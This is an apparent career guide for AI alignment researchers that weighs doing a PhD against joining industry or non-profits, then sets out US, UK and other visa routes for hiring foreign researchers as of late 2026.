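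A doctorate also gives access to faculty posts, and a professor can influence far more research than one person could do alone. Krueger expected to spend about $1 million a year, and Cambridge's rules let him supervise up to eight doctoral students at once. By January 2023 he had seven, who largely chose their own research directions, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. He also pointed out in his 2022 post that a researcher at Cambridge can run a group and supervise students without a tenure-track job or teaching duties. A researcher at an institute may have as much freedom, but only if the director agrees.

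### The case against

80,000 Hours says a doctorate takes four to six years, and students have to live on very little during that time. Transformer reports that the average computer science stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Gleave warns that the drop in income feels much worse to someone coming from industry than to a new graduate.

Students also have to publish. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* describes academics whose first thought about a new project is whether it would make a popular paper. A student can lose months to a rejection or to another group publishing the same result first. The essay claims that most papers, even successful ones, have no practical effect because the AI companies never adopt their ideas. Academics may spend years on a problem that nobody at the companies has, because they don't hear about safety problems as they come up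 the way researchers inside a company do.

One reader of Gleave's post objected more harshly that many doctoral programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. They concluded that almost any other job would be better preparation than working under a poor supervisor. Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should avoid them. But he had seen plenty of people become good researchers despite a weak supervisor, since they also learned from postdocs, other students and peer review. He admitted that he couldn't tell how much of their success came from the programmes having selected able people.

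Gleave and his critics are both generalising from people they know. Finding out what a doctorate adds would require comparing people who did one with equally able people who didn't, and no such comparison appears to exist for alignment research.

Limited computing power restricts what students can study, though how much depends on the topic. A university group can't train a model as large as the ones AI companies sell. It can examine smaller models, build tests, or look for inputs that make a model misbehave, and it can afford modest experiments on large models. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls lack of computing power a "medium-sized" problem, but describes its writer repeatedly giving up on ideas that seemed to need too much of it.

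Krueger said in 2022 that outsiders could study openly available models, and that AI companies seemed keen to give academics access to their own. He added that junior company staff might not have much more freedom than outsiders, because the companies favour large group projects. But he admitted that he had worked with large models less than he wanted. In 2025 he told Transformer that many researchers still feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, even though access varies a lot within companies.

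Doctoral students also tend to be unhappy. They often work alone on hard problems, perhaps with one meeting a week, and may wait months for any sign of success. Gleave agrees but suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits are just as unhappy. Krueger found his doctorate hard because few people around him understood or cared about the risks of AI. He has advised students to coordinate their applications so that several end up at the same university.

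### Whether five years is too long

Many people in the field expect AI to transform the world soon, perhaps before someone starting a PhD now could finish. Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead by any route. He sees little point in trying if transformative AI is five years away, but if it is ten years away, a new research lead would still have five years to use the training.

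One participant in the discussion of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* objected that the arrival date of advanced AI is uncertain, so it would be a mistake to wait five years before doing any research. Another replied that research needn't be useful in every possible future, and that if a doctorate made someone's work three times as good, they might achieve more in half the time.

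A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose alignment research by humans is useful for T more years. A person who starts work now produces T years of ordinary output. Another person spends d years on a doctorate, during which each year is worth a fraction f of an ordinary year, and then produces q times the ordinary output. The second person achieves more if

fd + q(T − d) > T, or T > d(q − f)/(q − 1)

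For a five-year doctorate, the break-even points are:

| Improvement from the doctorate (q) | If doctoral research is worth nothing (f = 0) | If it is worth half as much as ordinary work (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 15 years | 10 years |
| 2 times | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | 7.5 years | 6.25 years |

The first person would also learn something in five years at work, so q has to be the advantage over a colleague with the same amount of job experience. Nobody has measured this advantage, but the table shows that a student whose thesis is itself useful alignment research needs a much smaller improvement to justify the time than one who spends five years on something unrelated.

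In a February 2026 survey of 59 people at one event, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of today's jobs by 2033. A five-year doctorate starting in September 2027 would end in 2032. If human research stopped mattering in 2033, a doctorate that tripled the quality of someone's work still wouldn't quite make up for the years spent on it in this model. But the respondents disagreed widely, and such AI wouldn't necessarily make human researchers useless immediately.

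Delay also makes a researcher's work less valuable, because each researcher adds less as the field grows. In replies to Krueger's 2022 post, two readers guessed that the same work loses between two thirds and nine tenths of its value if it comes a decade later. At the same rate, a five-year delay would divide its value by about 1.7 to 3.2. Krueger leaned the other way. He suspected that there may be little anyone can do if transformative AI comes very soon, in which case researchers should concentrate on futures where they have more time.

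80,000 Hours advises people not to let such forecasts decide the matter. It thinks that how well a programme suits the person matters more than the delay, and that a student can leave fairly easily if AI advances faster than expected. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also recommends treating a doctorate as a trial, and its writer left theirs. But it warns that many students who should quit don't, because quitting feels like failure.

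### How the answer differs by type of work

The case for a doctorate is probably strongest in theoretical research. Theorists need little computing power, and many have a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science, although companies and institutes don't always require one. There are few junior jobs outside doctoral programmes. 80,000 Hours thinks most positions assisting with theoretical research are at universities, many of them held by doctoral students, and names ARC as the main non-profit employer. A doctorate may therefore be the most realistic job available to a would-be theorist, as well as a qualification for later ones.

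For experimental work on AI models, the need for a PhD depends on whether someone wants to choose the experiments or carry them out. Gleave advises anyone who wants to become very good at carrying them out to join a strong team as a research engineer, because they will learn faster there than in a PhD. He thinks a year or two of this work is also useful preparation for a PhD, provided that they can publish and get a good reference.

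Engineers have the least reason to do a PhD. An Anthropic engineer estimated in about 2021 that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning for an engineering job in a few months of full-time study. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that bachelor's and master's degrees are a more efficient use of time than a PhD, and that it is sometimes worth starting a PhD without finishing it.

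In governance, a doctorate can make officials and other experts take someone more seriously, but practical experience seems to be scarcer. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Those who hired for governance said many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, but only a few of the 23 worked in governance, so this is thin evidence. Some employers care about doctorates. One job-seeker found that nearly 60% of research staff at the European think tanks they looked at had one, though these weren't specifically AI organisations.

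### How the advice has changed

Before 2023, career advisers usually told people who wanted to do technical safety research to start with a machine learning PhD at a good university. University centres and DeepMind, which had a large share of the best research jobs, were likely to require one. The advice was never unanimous. Older articles from 80,000 Hours include a 2017 guide to machine learning PhDs and an interview from about a year later, "PhD or programming?", about faster ways in for engineers. One such engineer, Daniel Ziegler, left his doctorate at Stanford and got a job at OpenAI after six weeks of preparation.

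By 2023, the emphasis was shifting from the degree to the mentor. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo told people with little research experience to find the best mentor they could, in a professor's lab or on a company internship. He noted that most of the best mentors weren't yet working on alignment. But because a PhD takes so long, he advised students to make sure before starting one that their supervisor would be excited about supervising alignment-relevant work.

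Ngo had tried several routes himself. He took a master's degree in machine learning, worked as an engineer at DeepMind and then spent a year on a philosophy doctorate at Cambridge, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ngo later worked on governance at OpenAI. He has since resigned and become an independent researcher, according to the podcast Manifold.

Gleave's 2024 post was partly a reaction against the move away from doctorates. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, which appeared late that year, was too. It was aimed at people who had finished a programme such as MATS without a job lined up, and recommended applying to PhDs even as a second choice, because safety jobs are hard to get and universities admit students only once a year. Someone who misses the winter deadlines has to wait until the September after next to start.

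Krueger's priorities have changed more than his stated views on doctorates. He is now a professor at the University of Montreal, and in November 2025 he announced that Evitable, a non-profit he had just founded, was hiring. He has spent much of 2026 writing for the public about regulation, data centres and the danger of AI systems escaping control. On the podcast For Humanity, he explained why he thinks that research alone won't be enough and that there may be less than five years left to change course, which is about the length of the doctoral training he defended in 2022.

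In the newest advice, from May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that people can move into work on AI risk within months. He recommends a short course, many conversations with people at the organisations they want to join, and a project to show employers. His advice covers every kind of job in the field, including operations and communications, so it doesn't directly contradict Gleave's.

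Teichman's interviews suggest that institutes and companies now care more about who has worked with a candidate than about credentials or even publications. Senior researchers have little time to train anyone, so employers want people who need hardly any supervision. They trust a recommendation from a safety researcher they know, but give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one of them put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A doctorate under a supervisor these employers trust may therefore help someone get hired far more than an equally good doctorate under someone they don't know.

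Some employers also told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A doctorate gives a student several years to show that they can work independently.

AI coding tools have changed the value of different kinds of training. Teichman found that experienced engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept bad designs, and someone has to rewrite the code later. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and to care more about research taste and the ability to direct AI systems. This weakens the case for spending years learning only to implement other people's ideas, but engineering knowledge is still useful because someone has to check the code.

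The same change seems to support Gleave's argument, because he thinks a good doctorate teaches research taste. But if an AI agent can run in two weeks an experiment that used to take six months, a person working alone also finds out much sooner which ideas were bad, and needs a supervisor's quick judgement less. A doctorate would then help most in subjects where experiments remain slow or can't settle the question, such as theory.

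Research taste may not stay scarce for long either. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who predicts a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. A student who began a doctorate in September 2027 would then be in their second year.

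## Which US visas can each kind of employer offer?

A foreign researcher who wants to work in the United States usually needs a visa that an employer applies for. None of the main work visas requires a doctorate. A university can apply for the most common one, the H-1B, at any time of year, and so can a charity if the immigration service accepts that research is a fundamental part of its work. Other charities and AI companies have to enter their candidates in an annual selection, and many candidates are not chosen.

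The rules below applied in early December 2026, but several court appeals and proposed regulations could still change them.

### How an H-1B works

The H-1B is for jobs that normally need at least a bachelor's degree in a field directly related to the work. The researcher must have such a degree, a foreign equivalent, or enough experience to substitute for one. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these cases, generally counts three years of skilled work as one year of university, so someone who never went to university would need about twelve years' experience.

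An H-1B job must normally require a relevant degree, so if an institute welcomes applicants without one, as METR and MIRI do, an official who reads its advertisements could conclude that the jobs don't qualify. Under a rule in force since January 2025, "normally" doesn't mean "always", so the institute can argue that nearly everyone who does this work has a relevant degree, even if it would make an exception for a remarkable candidate.

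The employer first asks the Department of Labor to certify a form in which it promises to pay the researcher at least the prevailing wage (the going rate for that occupation in that area) or what it pays similar staff, whichever is higher. It then sends a petition to USCIS. Once USCIS approves the petition, a researcher abroad applies for the visa at a US consulate, while one already in the country can usually change status without leaving. Approval lasts up to three years, and the researcher can normally stay six years in total.

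Congress limits new H-1Bs to 85,000 a year. Of these, 65,000 are open to anyone who qualifies and 20,000 are for people with a master's degree or doctorate from a US university. Employers whose petitions count towards the limit are "cap-subject". They have to register each candidate in March, and can file a petition only for those USCIS selects.

According to National Law Review's *UPDATE on the H-1B Selection System for FY 2027 Registration Season* (2026), employers registered candidates for the latest round, which covered the fiscal year starting in October 2026, between 4 and 19 March, at $215 each. From 1 April to 30 June, they could file petitions for selected candidates, for jobs starting no earlier than 1 October. USCIS announced on 17 July that it had enough petitions and would make no more selections, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Reaches FY 2027 H-1B Cap* (2026). A candidate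 who received an offer in April 2026 had therefore missed registration and could not start before October 2027.

### Which employers are exempt from the limit

Four kinds of employer can sponsor "cap-exempt" H-1Bs, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, lists them:

- universities and colleges
- non-profits related to or affiliated with a university
- non-profit research organisations
- government research organisations

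Employers exempt from the H-1B cap can file at any time of year, and the researcher can start as soon as the paperwork allows. CHAI's researchers qualify because their employer is the University of California. An institute may also qualify through a formal affiliation with a university, but most alignment institutes would have to qualify as non-profit research organisations.

Since 17 January 2025, a non-profit has met that definition if research is "a fundamental activity" of the organisation, even if it has other fundamental activities. Previously, research had to be its main activity. The research can be basic (aimed at understanding something without a particular use in mind) or applied (aimed at finding a way to meet a recognised need), and it can be in the social sciences or humanities as well as the natural sciences. The organisation must also be tax-exempt under one of three sections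 of the tax code, including the one that covers ordinary charities.

The new wording matters for an organisation like MIRI, which now budgets more for outreach than for research. Under the old wording, MIRI would have struggled to show that research was its main activity, but it can now plausibly call research one of its fundamental activities. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center have a simpler case because they do little except research. A charity that only trains researchers or rents them desks has a much weaker case. If a project works through a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor is the employer, so it has to qualify.

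There is no official register of non-profit research organisations, so an institute has to prove its status when it files a petition. It normally sends the tax authority's letter confirming its tax exemption, its founding documents, and evidence that it does research, such as publications, annual reports, grant agreements and a budget showing how much goes to research. An institute founded three months ago may have only a research plan and a grant to show. USCIS can ask for more evidence or refuse the petition, and by then the institute may have missed the March registration. One approval makes the next easier to get but doesn't guarantee it.

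METR has said in past job advertisements that it can probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B. FAR.AI has offered to sponsor visas for staff who work in person. Candidates can check an institute's record in the figures USCIS publishes on each employer's petitions. USCIS also publishes the number of candidates each employer registers for the March selection, as EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026) shows for three large technology firms. An institute that registers candidates probably didn't expect to be exempt, or wasn't sure.

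The exemption belongs to the job, so a researcher can't take it to a company. If someone goes straight from abroad to a university or an exempt institute and later gets an offer from Anthropic, Anthropic has to register them in March like any other new candidate. The researcher can keep the exempt job while they wait. They can also take a second job at a company without going through the selection, as long as the exempt job continues.

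An outside job offer is worth less to a foreign researcher if it depends on the H-1B lottery. This makes foreign staff easier for an institute to keep, which helps a charity that can't offer shares, but it also gives those staff less power to bargain over pay.

The exemption could become narrower. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, listed a revision of the exemption among its planned regulations. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026), published on 4 December, does not include such a change among the developments employers should prepare for, although its advice is mainly for cap-subject employers. State governments can also stop their own universities from using the exemption. In January 2026 the governor of Texas told the state's public universities not to file new H-1B petitions until the end of May 2027 unless a state agency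 gives permission.

### The odds for cap-subject employers

USCIS used to select candidates at random, but since February 2026 it has given better odds to those with higher pay. The Department of Labor divides pay in each occupation and area into four levels, and a candidate gets one entry in the draw for each level their salary reaches. For example, a mechanical engineer near Detroit needed a salary of $77,792 for Level I and $125,362 for Level IV in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

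*Are US companies suddenly winning more H-1B slots than ever before?* (Financial Express) gives DHS's estimate of the chance of selection at each wage level. If an employer registers the same person three years in a row, with chance p each year, the chance of at least one selection is 1 − (1 − p)³.

| Wage level | Entries | DHS's estimate for one year (p) | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
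| I (entry level) | 1 | 15.3% | 39% |
| II (qualified) | 2 | 30.6% | 67% |
| III (experienced) | 3 | 45.9% | 84% |
| IV (fully competent) | 4 | 61.2% | 94% |

The odds in March 2026 were probably better than this. Registrations fell from 343,981 to about 211,600, according to Financial Express' *H-1B registrations tumble 38% in FY27*. In earlier years USCIS had selected about one candidate in three. If it selected roughly 115,000 people in 2026, as in 2025, the average chance was about 54%, which would give a candidate a 90% chance of being selected at least once in three years at the same odds. Immigration lawyers' reports also suggest better odds. One firm's largest clients had between 44% and 71% of their candidates selected, though big companies that pay well aren't typical. USCIS had not released detailed selection rates by the end of July, according to National Law Review's *Weighted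 Odds* (2026).

These odds will fall if employers return to the draw, which they may do now that the courts have blocked a $100,000 charge on hiring from abroad. The government attributes the drop in registrations partly to that charge. The formula also applies only if the employer will wait, and a charity on a two-year grant may be unable to.

Weighting by pay favours AI companies over most cap-subject charities. METR's lowest advertised research salary, $285,548, would probably get a candidate in Berkeley four entries, but METR expects to be exempt from the cap anyway. A charity paying $120,000, the bottom of the range at both MIRI and FAR.AI, would probably get its candidate only one or two. In some occupations, that salary might be below the legal minimum.

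Several employers can register the same person, but this may lower that person's chances because USCIS uses the lowest wage level among the registrations, as Employment Law Worldview explains. Someone with a Level IV offer from a company and a Level II offer from a charity would get two entries instead of four. USCIS may also refuse or revoke the petition of an employer that exaggerates the wage level.

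The wage levels may soon rise. In March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed raising Level I from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay for the occupation, and Level IV from the 67th to the 88th. Someone paid at the 60th percentile would drop from Level III to Level II. The final version was under White House review in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*, and could take effect before the March 2027 selection.

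Exempt employers also have to pay the prevailing wage, but the Congressional Research Service's *New H-1B Fee and Other Recent H-1B Developments* notes that universities and non-profit research organisations have separate prevailing wages, so a university can pay ordinary academic salaries without matching local technology companies.

### The dispute over a $100,000 charge

On 19 September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. His proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), took effect two days later and was due to last a year. It did not automatically exempt universities or research non-profits. The homeland security secretary could waive the payment for a person, a company or an industry if she judged the hiring to be in the national interest.

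In October 2025, USCIS confirmed that employers didn't owe the $100,000 H-1B payment for someone changing status within the United States, the National Law Review reported. Berkeley could therefore hire a foreign student graduating from Stanford without owing the payment, but would owe it for a similar graduate living in Oxford. Bloomberg Law found that the payment stifled nearly all overseas H-1B hiring by universities and hospitals, according to Financial Express. The Financial Express article gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because the payment is more than most American postdocs earn in a year.

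Employers, unions and universities challenged the policy in several courts. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities lost in Washington in December 2025. But on 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states, finding that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorised, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026).

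Sorokin suspended his ruling four days later so that the government could seek emergency relief, and employers again had to pay. On 24 July a federal appeals court, the First Circuit, refused to keep the payment in force during the appeal. The court reasoned that Congress must clearly authorise a charge of this kind, and that the two laws Trump relied on never mention payments (Mondaq, 2026). The government didn't dispute that no president had used either law to impose such a charge before.

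On 18 September, Trump extended the policy to 21 September 2027, even though his officials couldn't collect the money. On 30 September, a federal court in California also blocked it, because the agencies had skipped the public consultation that the law requires before a new regulation. The government could correct that by holding a consultation, but this wouldn't solve the problem identified in Massachusetts, because consultation can't give an agency a power that Congress withheld.

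The government has appealed against the California ruling too. An immigration law firm quoted in Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* said that in October USCIS began approving petitions without the $100,000 payment, though some had waited longer than the 15 business days USCIS promises employers who pay for a fast decision. The $100,000 payment was still blocked on 4 December.

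A university that hires from abroad now still risks a $100,000 bill. The National Law Review, citing USCIS's website, reports that DHS intends to collect the money if the courts lift their orders. Employers who have already paid don't know whether they will get a refund. A large university could absorb the unexpected bill, but an institute with five staff might have to cancel another hire.

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate charge through the normal regulatory process. DHS published the proposal on 25 August, and the public comment period closed on 24 September.

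| | $100,000 payment | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | All, including universities and research non-profits | Cap-subject employers only |
| Workers | Mainly those hired from abroad | Those abroad and those already in the United States |
| Created by | Presidential proclamation | DHS regulation |
| Position on 4 December 2026 | Blocked, with appeals pending | Not in force |

The proposed fee threatens universities and exempt institutes much less than the $100,000 payment does. It could be worse than the payment for a cap-subject charity, because hiring someone already in the country would no longer avoid the charge. The fee equals 86% of a $120,000 salary. If the courts also revived the payment, a cap-subject charity could owe $203,265 for one person hired from abroad.

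The fee is meant to help pay for immigration work across six departments and agencies, including the immigration courts. DHS expects it to raise about $8.8 billion a year, based on 85,000 petitions, according to Republic World's *After Court Setback, Trump Administration Proposes Fresh $103,265 Fee On H-1B Visas*. This estimate assumes employers will still fill every place at the higher price. If they don't, the remaining candidates will be more likely to be selected, but they will have much more trouble finding a charity that can afford to hire them.

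A recent executive order could also affect institutes that depend on grants. It directs agencies to consider an employer's recent or planned layoffs of similar American workers when they review certain H-1B cases. An institute that lost a grant, laid off two engineers and later sponsored a foreign engineer might have to explain the sponsorship.

### Visas that avoid the H-1B selection

Other visas are open to some researchers, and most work equally well at a university or an institute.

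| Visa | Which employers can use it | What the researcher needs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A | Any | Evidence of extraordinary ability | Up to 3 years, then extensions |
| J-1 research scholar | Universities and other approved sponsors | An approved research placement | Up to 5 years |
| F-1 with post-study work permission | Any, with extra conditions after the first year | A US degree | 1 year, or 3 in science and technology |
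| TN | Any, if the job is on a fixed list | Canadian or Mexican citizenship, usually a degree | Up to 3 years, renewable |
| E-3 | Any | Australian citizenship and a relevant degree | Up to 2 years, renewable |
| H-1B1 | Any | Chilean or Singaporean citizenship and a relevant degree | 1 year, renewable |

**O-1A.** This visa has no yearly limit, no minimum wage level and no degree requirement. Unless the researcher has won a major international prize, the employer must show that they meet at least three of eight criteria:

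- nationally or internationally recognised prizes
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- press coverage of the person's work
- judging other people's work
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
- an essential role at an organisation with a distinguished reputation
- high pay

A machine learning researcher may meet two of these criteria fairly early, by publishing papers and reviewing for conferences. METR or Redwood can often pay enough to meet a third, while a university on a fixed pay scale usually can't. Meeting three criteria doesn't guarantee approval, because USCIS then considers all the evidence and decides whether the person is among the small percentage at the very top of their field. A new institute may also find it hard to prove that it has a distinguished reputation, even if it is well known in alignment research.

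An O-1A is therefore the best option for an exceptional researcher without a degree, but it is a poor fit for a promising beginner. It can also work for someone who is repeatedly not chosen in the H-1B selection, if they have published enough by then.

Universities use the **J-1** exchange visa for visiting researchers and many postdocs. Only sponsors approved by the State Department can issue the necessary form. Most universities are approved, but small institutes usually aren't. An institute can sometimes use an outside sponsor to host an intern for up to a year or a trainee for up to 18 months, but these are training placements, not normal research jobs.

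Some J-1 visitors must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence. This applies if the US or their home government funded the exchange, or if their skills are on a US list of those their country needs. The State Department removed China, India and other countries from that list in December 2024. Visitors subject to the rule can apply for a waiver, often with a letter from their government saying it doesn't object. They can also get an O-1A, but have to collect the visa at a consulate abroad.

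**Student work permission.** Foreign students in the United States normally hold an F-1 visa. After graduating, they can work for a year in a job related to their degree under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can add two years if the employer provides a training plan and uses E-Verify, a government system for checking the right to work. A small institute can do both, so it can hire a recent foreign graduate of a US university much more easily than someone of equal ability abroad.

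The extra time also lets a cap-subject employer enter the graduate in about three H-1B selections. However, OPT may become very expensive. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (October 2026) proposes charging $70,000 for a student's initial permission and $30,000 for any later one. Few students could pay this themselves, so an employer would probably have to. Unlike the proposed H-1B fee, this charge applies to the student's permission, so it would also be due for graduates hired by universities.

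On 16 November, a Massachusetts court struck down another attempt to tighten student visas, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”*. The DHS rule would have limited most F-1 and J-1 stays to four years at a time, forcing many doctoral students to seek an extension before finishing. Students and exchange visitors can still generally stay until they finish an authorised programme.

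The TN visa is for Canadian and Mexican citizens, under their countries' trade agreement with the United States. Canadians can apply at the border without the employer first petitioning USCIS. The job must match a listed profession. Machine learning research isn't on the list, so an institute usually has to present it as the work of an engineer, mathematician or computer systems analyst. The list includes research assistants, but only at universities and colleges.

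The E-3 visa is open to 10,500 Australians a year, which has been more than enough to meet demand. The H-1B1 sets aside 6,800 places a year for citizens of Chile and Singapore. Both visas have a degree requirement similar to the H-1B's, but neither has a March lottery. An institute that can't get a cap-exempt H-1B may therefore have little trouble hiring a Canadian or an Australian, while an equally qualified Brazilian would have to enter the H-1B lottery.

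A travel ban that Trump ordered in June 2025 and widened that December stops most nationals of certain countries, including Iran, from getting any of these visas, whoever the employer is.

Researchers who want to stay permanently need a green card. Some can apply without an employer if their record is strong enough. Another common route is the category for outstanding professors and researchers. A private employer can use it only if it has at least three full-time researchers and documented achievements. The smallest institutes may not meet this condition, which doesn't apply to universities.

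### One researcher, three employers

Suppose a 25-year-old machine learning engineer in Bangalore has an Indian bachelor's degree in computer science, two workshop papers and no doctorate. In December 2026 she receives an offer from an American employer. She isn't yet a strong O-1A candidate, has never studied in the United States and isn't eligible for any visa reserved for particular nationalities.

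If the offer comes from a university, she can apply for a cap-exempt H-1B immediately. The professor has to find her a post that requires a bachelor's degree rather than a PhD, such as research engineer. With fast processing, she might have an approved petition by February. She then needs a consular appointment, and delays in India could push her start into the spring or summer. The university could also consider a J-1, which would avoid the risk of a $100,000 bill, but its rules may require more research experience than she has.

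If USCIS has already accepted the institute as a non-profit research organisation, a researcher it hires can follow the same H-1B timetable as at a university. The job may pay several times as much as the university's. The institute also risks having to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee if the government wins its appeals, and a careful director would keep that amount in reserve.

If her offer instead comes from a charity that mainly runs training courses, and USCIS doesn't accept research as one of the charity's fundamental activities, the charity has to register her in March 2027. By DHS's estimates, at Level II she has a 31% chance of starting in October 2027, 21% in October 2028 and 15% in October 2029, and a 33% chance of not being selected at all. Without a US master's degree, she can't compete for the extra 20,000 places, so her odds may be a little worse than these averages, but another year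 with few registrations would improve them. If the $103,265 fee is in force when the charity files, it must pay that too.

The charity could employ her in India while she waits, if it can manage a remote researcher twelve or thirteen time zones away. If she is selected, she can move to Anthropic or any other company during the rest of her six years without entering the selection again, because she has already counted towards the limit. The university and the research institute can't give her this advantage.

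## Which routes are open in Britain, Canada and the European Union?

Britain, Canada and Germany have no equivalent of the American H-1B selection for their main work visas, so an employer that meets the conditions can hire a foreign researcher at any time of year. This helps small charities, but universities still have an advantage because each country also has special routes for researchers, most of which favour employers that an official body has approved. The British rules below applied in early December 2026, the Canadian permit rules and fees in 2025, and the German ones in January 2026.

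### Britain's Skilled Worker visa

Charities and universities can both hire researchers on the Skilled Worker visa, Britain's main work visa. The employer first needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office. According to the government's guide *Skilled Worker visa*, a licence costs £611 for a charity or small business and £1,682 for other organisations, and usually takes about eight weeks. The employer then issues a certificate of sponsorship, an electronic record whose number the researcher needs for the visa application.

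The job must be in an occupation that the government classes as "higher skilled", such as scientist or programmer. This test applies to the occupation, not the person, so an institute can sponsor an engineer who never went to university.

The salary must reach £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. An engineer on £42,000 doesn't qualify if the going rate is £45,000. The guide's page on when an employer can pay less sets lower limits for some people, who must meet both conditions in their row:

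| Applicant | Share of the going rate | Minimum salary |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | 100% | £41,700 |
| PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, relevant to the job | 80% | £33,400 |
| Relevant PhD in another subject | 90% | £37,500 |
| Postdoc in certain science and university jobs | 70% | £33,400 |
| Under 26, a student or recent graduate, or in professional training | 70% | £33,400 |

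Universities rely on these discounts. Cambridge's pay for research associates starts at £37,694, so a new postdoc there would usually need a discount. Under every row of the table, Cambridge would be unable to sponsor a research assistant at £31,236, the bottom of the range it advertised in April 2026. A researcher who uses the postdoc discount can stay for a total of four years at most, including any time on a Graduate visa, which lets foreign students work after a British degree.

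The October 2026 Budget promised new salary rules from spring 2027, and *Budget 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm VWV, lists the abolition of the PhD discount among them. The government will lower going rates from the median wage for each occupation to the 25th percentile, but it will raise the general threshold, currently £41,700. It plans a single discount for students, recent graduates and people in professional training. If postdocs don't count as recent graduates, a university may have to pay a new foreign postdoc several thousand pounds more than the bottom of its pay scale, or find them a different visa.

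A Skilled Worker whose job ends currently has 60 days to find another sponsor, according to Withers' *UK Budget 2026* (2026). This is a serious risk for someone on a short grant. The government wants to allow up to six months, but only for the "highest skilled", a group it hasn't yet defined.

### The Global Talent visa

Britain's Global Talent visa lets a researcher work for any employer or be self-employed for up to five years at a time, with no minimum salary or language test, as Lewis Silkin's *Global Talent Expansion* (2026) explains. Someone could enter Britain for a Cambridge postdoc and later join a five-person charity without a new visa. Oxford's *Global Talent update* encourages departments to consider this route before sponsoring a Skilled Worker, because it is more flexible and often cheaper.

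Applicants for Britain's Global Talent visa first need an endorsement from an approved body, unless they have won certain major prizes. *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes four ways for a researcher to get this endorsement.

For the **academic or research appointment** route, the employer must be a university or another institution on an official list. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which runs the route with two other academies, published a list in July 2026 that includes the Alan Turing Institute, the BBC and the Scotch Whisky Research Institute, but no independent alignment institute.

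The job description must make a PhD or equivalent research experience essential. The job does not qualify if the description calls a PhD "desirable" or accepts a master's degree instead. The interview panel must include at least three academic, research or innovation representatives, and the employer must obtain two references and consult an expert in the field. Universities already do most of this. An institute that hires through a coding test and a two-day trial would have to add a formal panel, even if it got onto the list.

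Gherson's *Changes to the Immigration Rules* (2026) reports that the government simplified this route in 2026. In April, applicants still had to lead or direct research, according to the official guide *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader*. Now research only has to be a primary function of their job, which makes it easier for postdocs on a professor's project to qualify.

A researcher qualifies if they hold a fellowship that the academies have approved, or held one in the last five years. They can use this route to join a charity, but the charity's own fellowships count only if the academies have approved them.

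**An approved grant** is the most useful fast route for someone without a doctorate, because UKRI accepts research assistants and specialists in graduate-level roles. The grant application must name either the person or their role, and the funder and host must both be on UKRI's lists. In 2024 the official guide also required a grant of at least £30,000 covering at least two years, with a year left on the person's contract and half their time spent on the project. Many grants for alignment research are too short to meet those conditions, as was the ten-month research assistant's contract that Cambridge advertised in 2025.

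In May 2026, the *UKRI list of approved research organisations* included every British university but no independent alignment institute. The government added more than 100 organisations to the list in July, including AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover. A charity can ask UKRI to add it, but its donor must also be an approved funder. Private foundations can qualify as funders, and recent additions include the Getty Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

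Applicants using the **peer review** route send a CV and a letter of recommendation, and don't need a job offer. According to the law firm Thorntons, they must have a PhD or equivalent research experience and show that they are a leader or potential leader in their field. Engineers can instead apply through a separate digital technology category.

For a university and a charity that isn't on either list, the routes compare like this:

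| Endorsement route | University | Unlisted charity |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Yes, if the job requires a PhD or equivalent research experience | No |
| Fellowship | Yes | Yes, if the researcher has an approved fellowship |
| Grant | Yes, if the funder is approved | No |
| Peer review | Yes | Yes |

An unlisted charity can therefore hire established researchers on this visa, but it can't help a promising beginner get one. Peer review may also become harder. Applications for standard endorsement rose from 2,700 in 2020 to 9,400 in 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026). In November 2026 the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, recommended sending fewer applications to full review without changing the standard for endorsement. It also wants guidelines against referees with a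 personal or commercial conflict of interest. AI safety is a small field, so some applicants may struggle to find a well-known referee who has never shared an employer or funder with them.

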